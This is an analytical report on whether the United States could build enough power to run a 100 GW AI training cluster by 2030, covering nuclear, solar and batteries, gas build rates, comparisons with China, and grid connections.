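| Source | Capacity by around 2030 | Expected timing | Adds electricity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 2.3 GW | late 2026 to early 2029 | yes |
| Upgrades | 1 GW under contract, 5 GW in the federal target | around 2030, some later | yes |
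| Small reactors | 0–0.5 GW | from 2030 | yes |
| New large reactors | none | mid-2030s | not by 2030 |
| Redirected output | about 5 GW | already under way, in stages | almost none |

The new supply would total 3 to 8 GW if the upgrades now under contract arrive on time. Much of it already has buyers, so a single cluster could count on very little of it.

### Federal plans for new large reactors

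The same presidential order calls for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. To help with this, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a conditional commitment of $17.5 billion in loans in June 2026. The loans would pay for parts for up to ten AP1000s, such as heavy forgings, which buyers may have to order years before installation. World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026) describes up to five loans, each for two reactors at one site. Westinghouse and a partner company would first have to put in $500 million each. Westinghouse says that ordering the parts early could save up to three years.

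Seven companies had signed letters of intent and identified sites, but in June the Department of Energy would not name them or say when it would choose. Analysts at the research firm Capstone expect Dominion, DTE and Entergy to be among the utilities that could benefit, according to *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors* (Walton, 2026).

The money comes to $1.75 billion per reactor, a tenth of what each Vogtle unit cost. McDermott and Daly point out that the loans are not construction loans, so the companies still have to finance the plants. Officials told reporters that construction could begin by 2030 and operation in the mid-2030s. Once running, all ten reactors together would supply about 10 GW on average, a tenth of what the cluster needs.

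Building the reactors would also take many workers. A PricewaterhouseCoopers study cited by World Nuclear News found that building ten AP1000s would support 44,300 jobs a year for 13 years. At the same ratio, 99 reactors would support about 440,000 jobs a year.

### Uranium and enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the type of atom that most reactors split, and enrichment plants raise this to between 4% and 5%. The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). If each tonne of fuel yields 50 gigawatt-days of heat and a third of the heat becomes electricity, the cluster's yearly needs are:

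- **Enriched fuel:** 100 GW × 365 days ÷ 0.33 ÷ 50 = about 2,200 tonnes.
- **Natural uranium:** 2,200 tonnes × 9.2 = about 20,000 tonnes, for fuel enriched to 4.5%.
- **Enrichment:** 2,200 tonnes × 6,900 SWU = about 15 million SWU.

The world's mines produced about 60,000 tonnes of uranium in 2024, and the cluster would need an extra third of that each year. The first fuel loads for 99 new reactors would take another 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes, close to a full year of world output. Uranium is plentiful in the ground, but a new mine can take ten years or more to open.

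Enrichment capacity is tighter. The present US fleet also needs about 15 million SWU a year, and the only large commercial enrichment plant in the country can supply about a third of that. Russia has over 40% of world capacity, but US law bans imports of its enriched uranium, and the last exemptions end at the start of 2028. In January 2026 the federal government awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand American enrichment, but the new capacity will first have to replace Russian supply for existing reactors.

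Neither shortage would stop a programme that took ten or fifteen years, because mines and enrichment plants could expand while the reactors were being built. At 2025 prices, nuclear fuel for the cluster would cost around $10 billion a year, about half the cost of gas for a fleet of combined-cycle plants.

### After 2030

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner mentions small reactors as one alternative to gas but doesn't count on large ones, which he says take a decade to build. The EIA similarly estimates up to five years for the NRC's review and five or more for construction.

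EIA's baseline projection puts US nuclear capacity at about 99 GW in 2050, almost the same as today. President Trump's target for that year is 400 GW, according to World Nuclear Association's *United States*. Reaching it would require adding more than 12 GW every year from now on, more than the US has ever added in a single year. If the ten federally backed reactors go well and orders follow, 20 to 40 GW of new nuclear capacity seems possible by 2040, but it would be shared among all customers.

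Reactors would arrive too late to launch the cluster but could help run it later. The chips would need replacing every few years, while the site and its power lines could last for decades. IFP suggests that small reactors could first supplement on-site gas plants and eventually replace them. If the industry were building 10 GW of reactors a year by the late 2030s, it could replace all the cluster's gas plants by about 2050, provided other customers did not take the reactors first.

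## Could solar panels and batteries supply it?

Solar panels and batteries make up 79% of the capacity that US developers planned to add in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Aschenbrenner mentions them only in a footnote, where he describes them as possible but "rougher" than gas. A 100 GW cluster would need at least 400 GW of panels and 1,400 GWh of batteries, about nine times the storage the country has installed. One determined buyer could perhaps run 10 to 25 GW of the cluster this way by the end of 2030.

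### Sizing the panels and batteries

A solar farm in the sunny Southwest produces about 25% of its capacity on average over a year:

100 GW ÷ 0.25 = 400 GW of panels.

That is a minimum, because it ignores losses and seasons. About 60% of the cluster's electricity would pass through a battery, and batteries return 80% to 90% of the energy they take in. Making up the loss raises the total to between 430 and 460 GW. A December day in the desert yields about two thirds as much electricity as an average day, so running the cluster through a typical December would take roughly 650 to 700 GW.

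The panels would supply the whole load for eight to ten hours on a clear day. Batteries would have to cover the rest, with some margin for ageing and overcast mornings. At 100 GW, 14 to 18 hours of storage comes to 1,400 to 1,800 GWh.

Long cloudy spells are harder to cover than nights. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) modelled off-grid power for AI training at 4,317 locations across the United States. In its model, cost depends much more on a site's worst five days than on its yearly sunshine. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive almost the same sunlight over a year, but the modelled cost of power is $210 per megawatt-hour (MWh) at the first and $610 at the second.

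One of their designs, in southern California, has 447 MW of panels and 1,056 MWh of batteries for a data centre that draws 65 MW at peak and probably about 50 MW on average. The system meets the full load in at least 99% of hours. Other designs are smaller relative to their load. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) uses average output to size a system for a 627 MW data centre in West Texas, and warns that the system would fall short during several cloudy days in a row. The think tank Ember, writing for Carbon Brief, tested 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries for a 1 GW load in 12 cities. The Al Dhafra project in Abu Dhabi combines 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver a steady 1 GW, according to Intersolar's *IRENA Study Quantifies Levelized Cost of Electricity for 24/7 Supply* (2026).

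| Design, scaled to a constant 100 GW | Panels | Storage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple yearly balance | 400 GW | 1,400–1,800 GWh | falls short in winter |
| S&P Global, West Texas | 430 GW | 1,440 GWh | falls short in long cloudy spells |
| Al Dhafra, Abu Dhabi | 520 GW | 1,900 GWh | designed for steady output |
| Ember | 600 GW | 1,700 GWh | nearly constant in the sunniest cities |
| Newkirk and colleagues, southern California | about 880 GW | about 2,100 GWh | 99% of hours |

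### Using gas for the last few hours

Much of the equipment in the 99% design is there for a few bad weeks. In a similar design for Albuquerque, the panels produce about eight times the load at midday in summer, and most of that electricity goes to waste.

If gas plants covered the worst 10% of hours, roughly 500 GW of panels and 1,500 GWh of batteries would probably be enough. With gas for 5% of hours, the cluster would need close to Ember's 600 GW and 1,700 GWh. Simple backup turbines running 5% to 10% of the time would burn an average of 1.2 to 2.3 Bcf/d of gas, compared with 23 Bcf/d if they ran constantly.

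Adding solar would save most of the gas but would hardly reduce the number of gas plants needed. In a week with little sun, the batteries would run down after the first night or two, and the panels might supply only a quarter of the load. The cluster would need 75 to 100 GW of generators, far more than the 20 to 35 GW of new gas capacity that one buyer could plausibly get by 2030 given the turbine shortage.

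The owner could instead let the cluster stop when power runs short. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of one H100 at its rental price of $2.40. On that basis, raising the power supply's availability from 90% to 99% is worth about $200 per MWh, which is more than it costs in every climate zone they tested except Seattle's. Going from 99% to 99.9% isn't worth the cost in any of those zones. A solar cluster would therefore make most sense at about 99% availability, which would leave it without full power for about 88 hours a year.

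Hydrogen could also carry energy from summer to winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) estimates that storing hydrogen in salt caverns would save a 1 GW data centre $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone. The saving is about $125 per MWh the site uses, which suggests how expensive it is to cover winter with batteries. But the hydrogen equipment industry is still small, and a builder could not count on it for a 100 GW cluster by 2030.

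### What the electricity would cost

Published cost estimates range from under $80 to more than $300 per MWh, largely because the studies assume different levels of reliability and different equipment prices.

S&P Global estimates that electricity would cost $130 per MWh from solar panels and batteries and $61 from a combined-cycle gas plant, before tax credits. It assumes $1,118 per kilowatt for solar panels and $2,103 per kilowatt for a ten-hour battery, or about $210 per kilowatt-hour of storage. Neither estimate includes reserve capacity, although the gas plant would be out of service about 9% of the time. S&P Global also assumes that all the solar electricity passes through the batteries, which overstates the losses.

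Battery prices may already be lower than that. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that a four-hour battery cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour to install in 2025, almost 30% less than a year earlier. At that price, S&P Global's design would cost roughly $10 to $15 less per MWh, but still about twice as much as gas.

Kyle Baranko and colleagues reached a result more favourable to solar because they included gas generators for bad weather. They found that a system with 90% solar power would cost $23 per MWh more than gas alone, and one with 44% solar would cost nearly the same as gas (summarised in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, North American Clean Energy).

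The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) found a similar effect in Las Vegas. According to Intersolar, a system there costs less than $80 per MWh if it covers 80% of a constant load and about $113 if it covers 95%. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports that IRENA also compares solar with new gas plants that cost more than $100 per MWh worldwide. A cluster in Texas or Appalachia would have much cheaper gas than most of the world, so S&P Global's $61 is the better comparison.

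| Study | Place | Covered by solar and batteries | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRENA | Las Vegas | 80% | under $80 |
| IRENA | Las Vegas | 95% | about $113 |
| Baranko and colleagues | US Southwest | 90%, with gas for the rest | $23 more than gas alone |
| Ember | sunniest cities | nearly 100% | about $100 |
| S&P Global | West Texas | 100% on an average day | $130 |
| Newkirk and colleagues | West Texas | 99% of hours | $270–330 |

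The last row is much higher mainly because 99% reliability takes about twice as many panels as S&P Global allows for. The $270 is for a site that runs entirely on direct current, which panels and batteries produce, so it avoids the cost and losses of conversion. With ordinary alternating current, the cost is $330. Some of the safety equipment for direct-current sites is not yet on the market.

At S&P Global's prices, 500 GW of panels and 1,500 GWh of batteries would cost about $870 billion, three to four times as much as the gas fleet. Its solar option costs $69 per MWh more than its gas option, which adds up to $60 billion a year for the cluster. Because idle chips lose value quickly, paying that extra amount for three years would be worthwhile if solar power arrived about four months sooner than gas. At the price Newkirk and colleagues give for West Texas, solar would have to arrive about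 ten months sooner.

They reach a similar conclusion for ordinary data centres. They assume that an off-grid solar site takes two years to build and a gas plant takes four, and they count the value of the computing lost while the chips wait. Solar is then the cheapest option in 85% of US locations. If gas takes only three years, solar is still cheapest in about 55%. If they ignore build times, gas is cheaper for large sites in most places.

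Those results are for a site with 100,000 GPUs and a peak load of 131 MW. The cluster would be about 760 times as large, so its builders could not assume that two years would be enough. They would have to order more batteries than the country has installed, and compete with every other solar developer for electricians and construction crews.

### How long it would take to build

Developers planned to add 43.4 GW of large-scale solar in 2026. Adding 400 GW would take more than nine years at that rate, or almost fifteen at the 27.2 GW they added in 2025. EIA counts the alternating-current power a solar farm can deliver, and developers usually install about 1.3 watts of panels for each watt of that. If the 400 GW refers to panel capacity, it would take about seven years at the 2026 rate.

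The largest solar project due in 2026, Tehuacana Creek in Texas, has a capacity of 837 MW. The cluster would need nearly 500 projects of that size, each with far more storage.

The shortage of batteries is greater. The United States had nearly 52 GW of battery capacity by the middle of 2026, according to Foley & Lardner. A typical US grid battery can run at full power for about three hours, so together they store roughly 155 GWh. The cluster would need 1,400 to 1,800 GWh, or nine to twelve times as much. According to ESS News' *Solar and storage to drive 86 GW US capacity surge in 2026* (2026), EIA expects battery capacity to pass 67 GW by the end of March 2027, which would store about 200 GWh at the same average duration.

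If developers kept adding 24 GW of batteries a year, as they planned for 2026, they would install 290 to 380 GWh from 2027 through 2030, depending on whether the batteries can run at full power for three hours or four. All those batteries would support only about 20 to 25 GW of the cluster, while the solar farms built in those years could support about twice as much. A determined buyer might persuade the industry to double its battery output and take most of the increase, which is the basis for the estimate of 10 to 25 GW.

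Doubling is more plausible for batteries than for gas turbines. Planned battery additions for 2026 were 60% above the previous year's record. Factories worldwide shipped more than 500 GWh of cells for stationary batteries in 2025, and solar factories can make over 1,000 GW of panels a year. But most of these factories are in China, so US trade policy is a large part of the problem.

Data centres also have little experience of running on off-grid solar and batteries. In *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, Reinhardt (2025) wrote that he knew of none running on this kind of system. He recommends testing sites of 1, 10 and then 100 MW for several months each, partly because the control software for larger sites doesn't exist yet. A 500 MW site would have about 5 million panels, so the 100 GW cluster would have about a billion. Early results from a small site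 are encouraging. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that a solar and battery system run by the data centre company Crusoe was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. Crusoe is expanding the site from four computing modules to 24.

Many developers want to supply their own power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counted 59 planned data centres, totalling about 90 GW, that would generate electricity on site from gas turbines and other sources. It also reported growing local opposition and doubts about reliability.

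### Tariffs, tax credits and permits

Federal policy has become less favourable to solar since Aschenbrenner wrote. Under a tax law of July 2025, a solar project that starts construction after 4 July 2026 gets a federal tax credit only if it is running by the end of 2027. A builder starting now would almost certainly miss that deadline. At S&P Global's prices, losing a 30% credit on 500 GW of panels would cost about $170 billion. Projects that started construction by 4 July 2026 generally have about four years to finish and still get the credit, so the builder could buy some of those instead.

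Batteries can still earn the credit into the 2030s, but new projects have to limit how much of their equipment comes from Chinese companies. In January 2026, one of the main US tariffs on Chinese grid batteries rose from 7.5% to 25%. In 2025, the government imposed steep duties on solar panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, which had been the main suppliers to the US market.

Replacing the supply would be harder for the builder than paying these costs. An industry expert consulted by Newkirk and colleagues estimated that a large order for a key battery material takes about 12 months to arrive from existing suppliers. Building a new supply chain from scratch, for example if China restricted exports, would take 18 to 36 months.

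Permits are hardest to get on federal land, which makes up about 80% of Nevada. In July 2025 the Interior Department began requiring the Secretary's office to approve many routine decisions on solar projects. That October it cancelled a joint environmental review of seven Nevada projects totalling 6.2 GW, leaving the developers to apply separately. Developers can avoid much of this in West Texas, where 95% of the land is private, according to Baranko and colleagues. Developers already planned to build 40% of the country's new solar capacity for 2026 in Texas.

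### Land

Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. At that density, 400 GW of panels would cover about 2,600 square miles, slightly more than Delaware, and the 880 GW design would cover about 5,700 square miles, slightly more than Connecticut. Reinhardt describes a layout with 19.7 square miles of panels for a 500 MW load, which scales to about 3,900 square miles for the 100 GW cluster, or a single square site more than 60 miles on each side.

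The Southwest has enough land. Baranko and colleagues found room there for more than 1,200 GW of data centres powered mainly by solar, twelve times what the cluster needs. Land is also a very small part of the cost. But assembling millions of acres from many owners within a year or two would be difficult, because a few refusals or lawsuits could delay large parts of the project.

### Solar power in orbit

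Some companies propose putting solar-powered data centres in orbit, where they would need no land and, on the right path, would be in almost constant sunlight. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose, and Google plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027. So far, companies have launched only very small systems, such as the satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 that the start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025 and used to run and train small AI models. The cluster would need about a hundred million times as much power. Elon Musk has suggested that satellites could provide 100 kW of computing per tonne, in which case the cluster would weigh a million tonnes. Putting it in orbit would take 10,000 launches of 100 tonnes each, compared with just over 300 orbital launches worldwide in 2025, most with much smaller loads.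 The satellites would also need very large radiators, because there is no air or water in space to carry away the chips' heat. Orbital data centres are therefore very unlikely to supply a meaningful share of 100 GW by 2030.

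## How fast would the US have to build, compared with what it builds now?

To have the cluster running by the end of 2030, its builders would need to add 25 GW of firm capacity a year from the end of 2026. That is about four times the gas-fired capacity that US developers planned to add for all customers in 2026. The country is adding more capacity than ever, but mostly solar farms and batteries. The plants that open in 2026 will probably supply only 14 to 16 GW on average. US developers have built gas plants fast enough for the cluster only once, in the early 2000s.

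### The rate the cluster needs

Building 100 GW in the six years from mid-2024, when Aschenbrenner published his essays, would have required about 17 GW a year. Four years now remain, so the required rate is 25 GW a year. A combined-cycle fleet needs about 124 GW of capacity to allow for breakdowns and hot weather, which raises the two rates to 21 and 31 GW a year. Moving the deadline to the end of 2032 would lower the current rate, including this reserve, from 31 to 21 GW a year.

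Builders could not add capacity at a steady rate, because few plants would be ready in the first year. Suppose they opened 6 GW in 2027, about as much gas capacity as the whole country now adds each year, and then increased their annual additions by the same amount every year. To reach a total of 124 GW by the end of 2030, they would have to open 56 GW in that year alone.

### What developers add now

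Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, according to EIA. EIA's *Table 4.6. Utility-Scale Capacity Additions, Retirements and Changes by Energy Source, 2024* lists 51 GW for 2024. Developers planned a record 86 GW for 2026 but will probably finish 65 to 70 GW.

| Capacity in GW | Solar | Batteries | Wind | Gas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 31.1 | 11 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 51 |
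| Added in 2025 | 27.2 | 15 | about 5 | about 5 | 53 |
| Planned for 2026 | 43.4 | 24 | 11.8 | 6.3 | 86 |
| Likely in 2026 | 31 | 18–22 | 10 | about 6 | 65–70 |

The solar and wind figures in the last row come from EIA's November outlook, in which solar capacity rises from 152 to 183 GW during 2026 and wind from 159 to 169 GW. The high figure for batteries assumes that operators finish everything they still had planned at mid-year, and the low figure is the pace of the past twelve months. Voltgrid News' *EIA: US Battery Fleet Hits 55.7 GW* (2026) reports federal figures showing that batteries grew by 18.2 GW, solar by 27.6 GW, wind by 10.0 GW and gas by 5.8 GW in the year to 30 September.

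To reach even the forecast 31 GW of solar in 2026, developers would have to open almost 20 GW between July and December, compared with about 15 GW in the second half of 2025. Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* counts 207 solar projects, totaling 11.5 GW, that opened between January and June.

Developers also fell short of their plans in 2025, adding 53 GW. In August they had still expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025). Much of the gap was in solar, for which EIA had expected 32.5 GW. PV Tech's *EIA: US to add record 43.4GW of new utility-scale solar PV capacity in 2026* links the slowdown largely to the Trump administration's policies on renewable energy.

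Most of the missing projects are delayed rather than cancelled. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a brief for the Environmental Defense Fund, found that developers cancelled 4.7% of planned clean power capacity in 2025 and 2.9% of planned fossil capacity. EIA expects another 40 GW of solar in 2027, which would include many of the projects that slipped from 2026. But for a cluster with a fixed opening date, a year's delay to a power plant is nearly as bad as a cancellation, because the chips lose value while they sit idle.

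### From nameplate to average output

A gigawatt of solar panels generates about a quarter as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of plant running constantly at full power. Multiplying each source's capacity by its capacity factor gives its average output, so the sources can be compared. The solar and wind factors below are the 2025 values in EIA's table of capacity factors for non-fossil power plants. The gas factor comes from North American Clean Energy's *During the Past Year, Renewables & Battery Storage Added 61.3-GW* (2026).

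| Planned for 2026 | Nameplate capacity | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 24.0% | 10.4 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 33.8% | 4.0 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 58.4% | 3.7 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | – | none |
| Total | 86 GW | 21% | 18 GW |

Batteries add nothing to the total because they only store electricity that other plants generate. The capacity factor for gas reflects how often operators run their plants, and they turn many down when demand is low or other electricity is cheaper. A cluster would run its plants as much as possible. At a 90% capacity factor, the 6.3 GW of gas would supply 5.7 GW, and the total would be 20 GW.

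The US would therefore have to build as much as it plans for 2026 every year for at least five years to match the cluster's consumption. Actual additions are lower. By the same method, the plants that opened in 2024 supply 11 to 13 GW on average, as do those that opened in 2025, and those opening in 2026 will likely supply 14 to 16 GW. Powering the cluster would take all the plants the country builds in eight or nine years at the 2025 rate, or in six or seven years at the likely 2026 rate.

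Other customers need most of that output. EIA expects US generation to grow by an average of 85 TWh a year over 2026 and 2027, equivalent to a constant 10 GW. Subtracting that from the likely 2026 additions leaves 4 to 6 GW a year. At that pace, the cluster wouldn't have enough power until the 2040s or later.

Annual averages also overstate how much power solar supplies in winter. In December 2025 US solar farms ran at 13.1% of capacity, compared with 31.9% in June. At those rates, the 43.4 GW of solar planned for 2026 would average about 14 GW in June and less than 6 GW in December. Wind partly makes up for this, because wind farms ran at 39.2% of capacity in December, compared with 23.1% in September. Together, the solar and wind farms in the plan would average about 18 GW in June and 10 GW in December.

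### Firm capacity and retirements

On the grid, a shortage of average output would be easier to fix than a shortage of firm capacity. Levitt and Giuffre, writing for S&P Global, note that coal and combined-cycle plants used only 50% to 55% of their capacity on average over the past decade. Their owners could generate far more electricity for a new customer by running them for more hours, but not on the hottest afternoons, when most of them are already in use.

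The United States has been adding very little firm capacity. In 2024 developers opened 2.5 GW of gas plants and one 1.1 GW nuclear reactor, while owners closed 5.2 GW of gas plants, 4.5 GW of coal plants and 0.3 GW of oil plants. The country therefore lost about 6 GW of firm capacity that year, even though it added 51 GW of nameplate capacity. Over the twelve months to September 2026, gas capacity grew by 5.8 GW and coal capacity shrank by 2.7 GW, a net gain of about 3 GW. The cluster would require a net gain eight times as large every year.

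Batteries help grid operators meet peaks that last a few hours, such as on a summer evening after sunset. Operators can therefore count part of the new battery capacity towards their reserves, so the 3 GW figure somewhat understates how much the grid has gained.

The gain would have been smaller if owners had retired plants on schedule. They planned to close 12.3 GW in 2025 but closed 4.6 GW, the least since 2008, according to EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026). The Department of Energy issued emergency orders to keep several large coal plants open. Each order lasts up to 90 days, but the department can renew it, as it did for the 1.3 GW J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. The operators of three other coal plants, totalling 2.2 GW, also postponed closures planned for 2025.

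Utilities had begun putting off coal retirements before those orders. Levitt and Giuffre count more than 37 GW of retirements that utilities have delayed since the start of 2023, or avoided by planning to convert the plants to gas. That is a third of the coal capacity that had an announced closing date. The full 37 GW would give the cluster a large part of its power without new plants, but utilities are keeping this capacity because they expect demand from their own customers to grow. Old coal plants also break down more often than new gas plants.

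EIA expects 13 GW of coal capacity to retire by the end of 2027. At coal's 2025 capacity factor of 48.7%, those plants generate about 6 GW on average, so replacing their electricity would take around five months of new US capacity at the likely 2026 rate. Replacing their firm capacity with gas would take two years of gas additions.

Levitt and Giuffre find more spare capacity in the existing grid than these figures suggest. They estimate that the United States has about 70 GW more capacity than it needs in its tightest hours, and that serving 85 GW of new data centres would take about 100 GW of capacity. At that ratio, a 100 GW cluster would need about 118 GW. If it could use the whole surplus, its builders would have to add only 48 GW, or 12 GW a year from the end of 2026.

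That rate would be much more achievable, but the surplus is unlikely to go to one customer. Other data centre developers had already requested the 85 GW by 2030, and their projects alone would more than use up the surplus. Much of the spare capacity is also in the wrong places. The surplus has fallen sharply on the PJM grid, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states and has some of the heaviest data centre demand.

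### What developers plan to build

Taylor and Reolfi report that, as of the second quarter of 2026, developers had about 285 GW of power projects planned or under construction and expected to finish 99% of that capacity by 2031. They also write that the planned gas plants would generate about as much electricity as the planned solar and wind farms combined. The total includes at least 54 GW of batteries. If the rest is almost entirely gas, solar and wind, it consists of about 70 GW of gas and 160 GW of solar and wind. Gas would then supply roughly 40 GW on average, and solar and wind together would supply about the same.

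Together, the power projects on the national list would therefore supply all customers with about 80 GW, a fifth less than the cluster alone would use. If the gas plants ran at 90% of capacity, the total would be just over 100 GW.

The list is less complete for later years, because developers do not report a solar farm or battery until they have planned it in some detail. Battery plans fall from 26 GW in 2027 to 14 GW in 2028, according to EIA, probably because developers have yet to report some projects. EIA's survey also leaves out plants with no grid connection, including some that data centre companies are building for themselves. Levitt and Giuffre count plans for more than 26 GW of power plants beside data centres by the early 2030s, though most are still in development.

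The near-term outlook for firm capacity is worse than the long list suggests. Voltgrid News reports that in the year to September 2027, gas capacity is due to grow by only 1.7 GW after retirements, and coal capacity is due to shrink by 3.6 GW. If owners keep to these plans, the US will lose about 2 GW of firm capacity in the first of the cluster's four years. New emergency orders could prevent some closures but would not speed up the construction of new plants.

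Gas construction should recover towards the end of the decade. Levitt and Giuffre expect developers to add 55 to 65 GW of gas capacity to the grid between 2025 and 2030, or only 9 to 11 GW a year. That is about double what they expected before the data centre boom. Most new gas plants in PJM's fast-track programme will not open before 2029, and Texas's efforts to speed up construction will have little effect until then. Levitt and Giuffre's forecast may be too low because it predates many recent turbine orders, but turbines ordered in 2026 will usually not produce electricity until after 2030.

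Solar could move faster, since developers need no turbines and can finish a farm in a year or two. Federal policy is the main uncertainty. According to Taylor and Reolfi, the Trump administration has limited permits on federal land and banned imports of solar inverters, which turn a panel's direct current into the alternating current the grid uses. Courts have reversed some of the administration's measures, but others remain in force. Developers are hurrying to finish projects before the tax credit deadline at the end of 2027, so solar additions could fall in 2028.

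### The gas boom of the early 2000s

In 2002 developers added 58 GW of capacity, 57 GW of it gas-fired. Running at 90% of capacity, those gas plants could have supplied a constant 51 GW, so two years of building at that rate would have been enough to power the cluster. That 51 GW is two and a half times what everything planned for 2026 would supply.

The boom also began from a low base of less than 10 GW of new gas plants a year in the late 1990s. From 2000 through 2004, developers added roughly 200 GW, an average of 40 GW a year. At that pace, they would have built the cluster's 124 GW fleet in about three years. The country clearly had the labour, land and engineering skill to build gas plants at this rate, even with a much smaller economy than today's.

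Congress and federal regulators opened wholesale electricity markets to independent companies during the 1990s, so these companies could build a plant without first securing a utility's customers. Gas was cheap, at $2 to $3 per million Btu for most of the decade. Combined-cycle plants had become much more efficient, and a developer could finish one in about two years. Banks lent freely against forecasts of high electricity prices, and turbine makers expanded their factories to meet the orders.

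Too many companies had made the same bet, and as their new plants opened, they pushed down the wholesale electricity prices that the owners needed to repay their loans. Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, and lenders became wary of the whole industry. Gas prices then rose above $5 in 2003 and to almost $9 in 2005, which made the plants expensive to run. NRG Energy and Mirant, two large independent producers, went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. Many of the new plants ran well under half their capacity for years.

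Some of the boom's conditions have returned. Gas costs about $3 again, and buyers are ordering turbines on a similar scale. US orders for large gas turbines reached 14 GW in 2024, a 20-year high, and another 18 GW in the first half of 2025, according to Levitt and Giuffre. Orders for all of 2025 came to 51 GW. Today's buyers are also in a stronger position than the independent producers were, because a technology company powering its own chips does not depend on the wholesale price, and electricity is a small part of its costs.

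The biggest difference is equipment supply. Turbine makers had spare capacity in the late 1990s, but today they have queues of several years. They might send the United States about 26 GW of gas turbines a year until the middle of 2029, enough for almost 40 GW of combined-cycle plants a year. The country could return to the boom's average pace around the end of the decade, but the cluster alone would need about 31 GW a year, leaving very little for anyone else.

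The builders of the boom also spread their plants over hundreds of sites. Many chose places where a gas pipeline crossed a power line with spare capacity, but few such places remain. Many companies were building at once, so a delay to one project hardly affected the others. The plants in a single 100 GW programme would all need the same crews, suppliers and permits at the same time. However, one buyer could standardise its plants and order parts in bulk, which independent developers could rarely do.

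The way the boom ended helps explain why turbine makers are slow to expand now. The cluster's owner would face a similar risk. If demand for AI fell short, the owner would be left with 124 GW of gas plants in a country that already has spare capacity for most of the year. That would be a larger surplus than any single developer held in 2002.

### China's pace

China adds almost enough electricity supply every year to run a 100 GW cluster. It added about 430 GW of capacity in 2024. The table converts this to average output using Chinese capacity factors, which are lower than American ones for solar and wind. All figures in the table are approximate.

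| Added in China in 2024 | Nameplate capacity | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 278 GW | 14% | 38 GW |
| Wind | 80 GW | 24% | 19 GW |
| Coal and gas | 54 GW | 50% | 27 GW |
| Hydro and nuclear | 18 GW | varies | 6 GW |
| Total | 430 GW | 21% | 90 GW |

China added more than eight times as much nameplate capacity as the United States that year, or seven to eight times as much measured by average output. In 2025 it added even more, including about 315 GW of solar and 120 GW of wind. Some of the new plants displaced generation from older ones, so not all of this was extra supply. Growth in consumption is a stricter measure, and China's consumption grew by about 630 TWh in 2024. At that rate, the cluster's 876 TWh would equal less than a year and a half of China's growth, compared with about ten years of US growth.

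China's electricity system is more than twice the size of the American one, which explains part of the gap. Its 2024 additions equaled about 8% of its average generation. The same percentage in the United States would be 40 GW a year, well above the 25 GW the cluster needs. So the required rate is not unusual for a large industrial country, but China reached it after decades of rapid growth in demand, which kept its factories and construction crews busy. State-owned companies run its grid and most of its large power plants, and state banks lend to them at low interest rates. US demand hardly grew for fifteen years, and much of the industry that would do this work shrank.

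In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to set a national goal of building 100 GW of new capacity a year, noting that the United States added 51 GW in 2024 while China added 429 GW. OpenAI has an interest in this goal because it would be one of the main customers for the electricity.

A target of 100 GW a year is not far above the 86 GW already planned for 2026. With the same mix of sources, each year's 100 GW would supply 21 to 23 GW on average. Four years of building would therefore supply 84 to 94 GW, slightly less than the cluster would use, with nothing left for other customers. If 31 GW of each year's 100 GW were combined-cycle gas plants, those plants alone could run the cluster after four years, leaving the solar, wind and batteries for everyone else. To do this, developers would have to open about five times as many gas plants each year as they do now.

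## Could the power reach the cluster, and must the cluster stand in one place?

A builder who applied today to connect a large data centre to the US grid could wait until the middle of 2031. Building gas plants on site avoids that wait but requires more reserve plants. The cluster doesn't have to stand in one place, because fibre-optic cables can link distant sites well enough to train one model. Splitting it up would make land, power lines and permits easier to get, but the country would still have to build nearly as many power plants as a single site would need.

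### Between the power plant and the chips

Before a large customer joins the grid, engineers model whether the new load would overload any line or make the voltage drop, including when another line or plant has failed. They then work out which upgrades the connection needs. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* explains why these studies are delayed. By the time one data centre finishes its study, other projects have joined the queue and changed what the local grid needs. Texas designed its process for 40 to 50 large projects and received 225 new requests in 2025.

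Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the wait for a grid connection at more than 55 months for loads above 200 MW. New power plants that feed the grid have a separate queue, where the wait averaged about five years when Epoch AI reviewed the constraints on AI growth in 2024.

The connection may also need new long-distance lines. The highest-capacity corridors in the United States have two 765-kilovolt circuits and carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Bringing 100 GW to one site would take 15 to 17 such corridors, plus spares in case one fails. A new transmission line typically takes about ten years to complete, mostly because of permits and disputes over the route.

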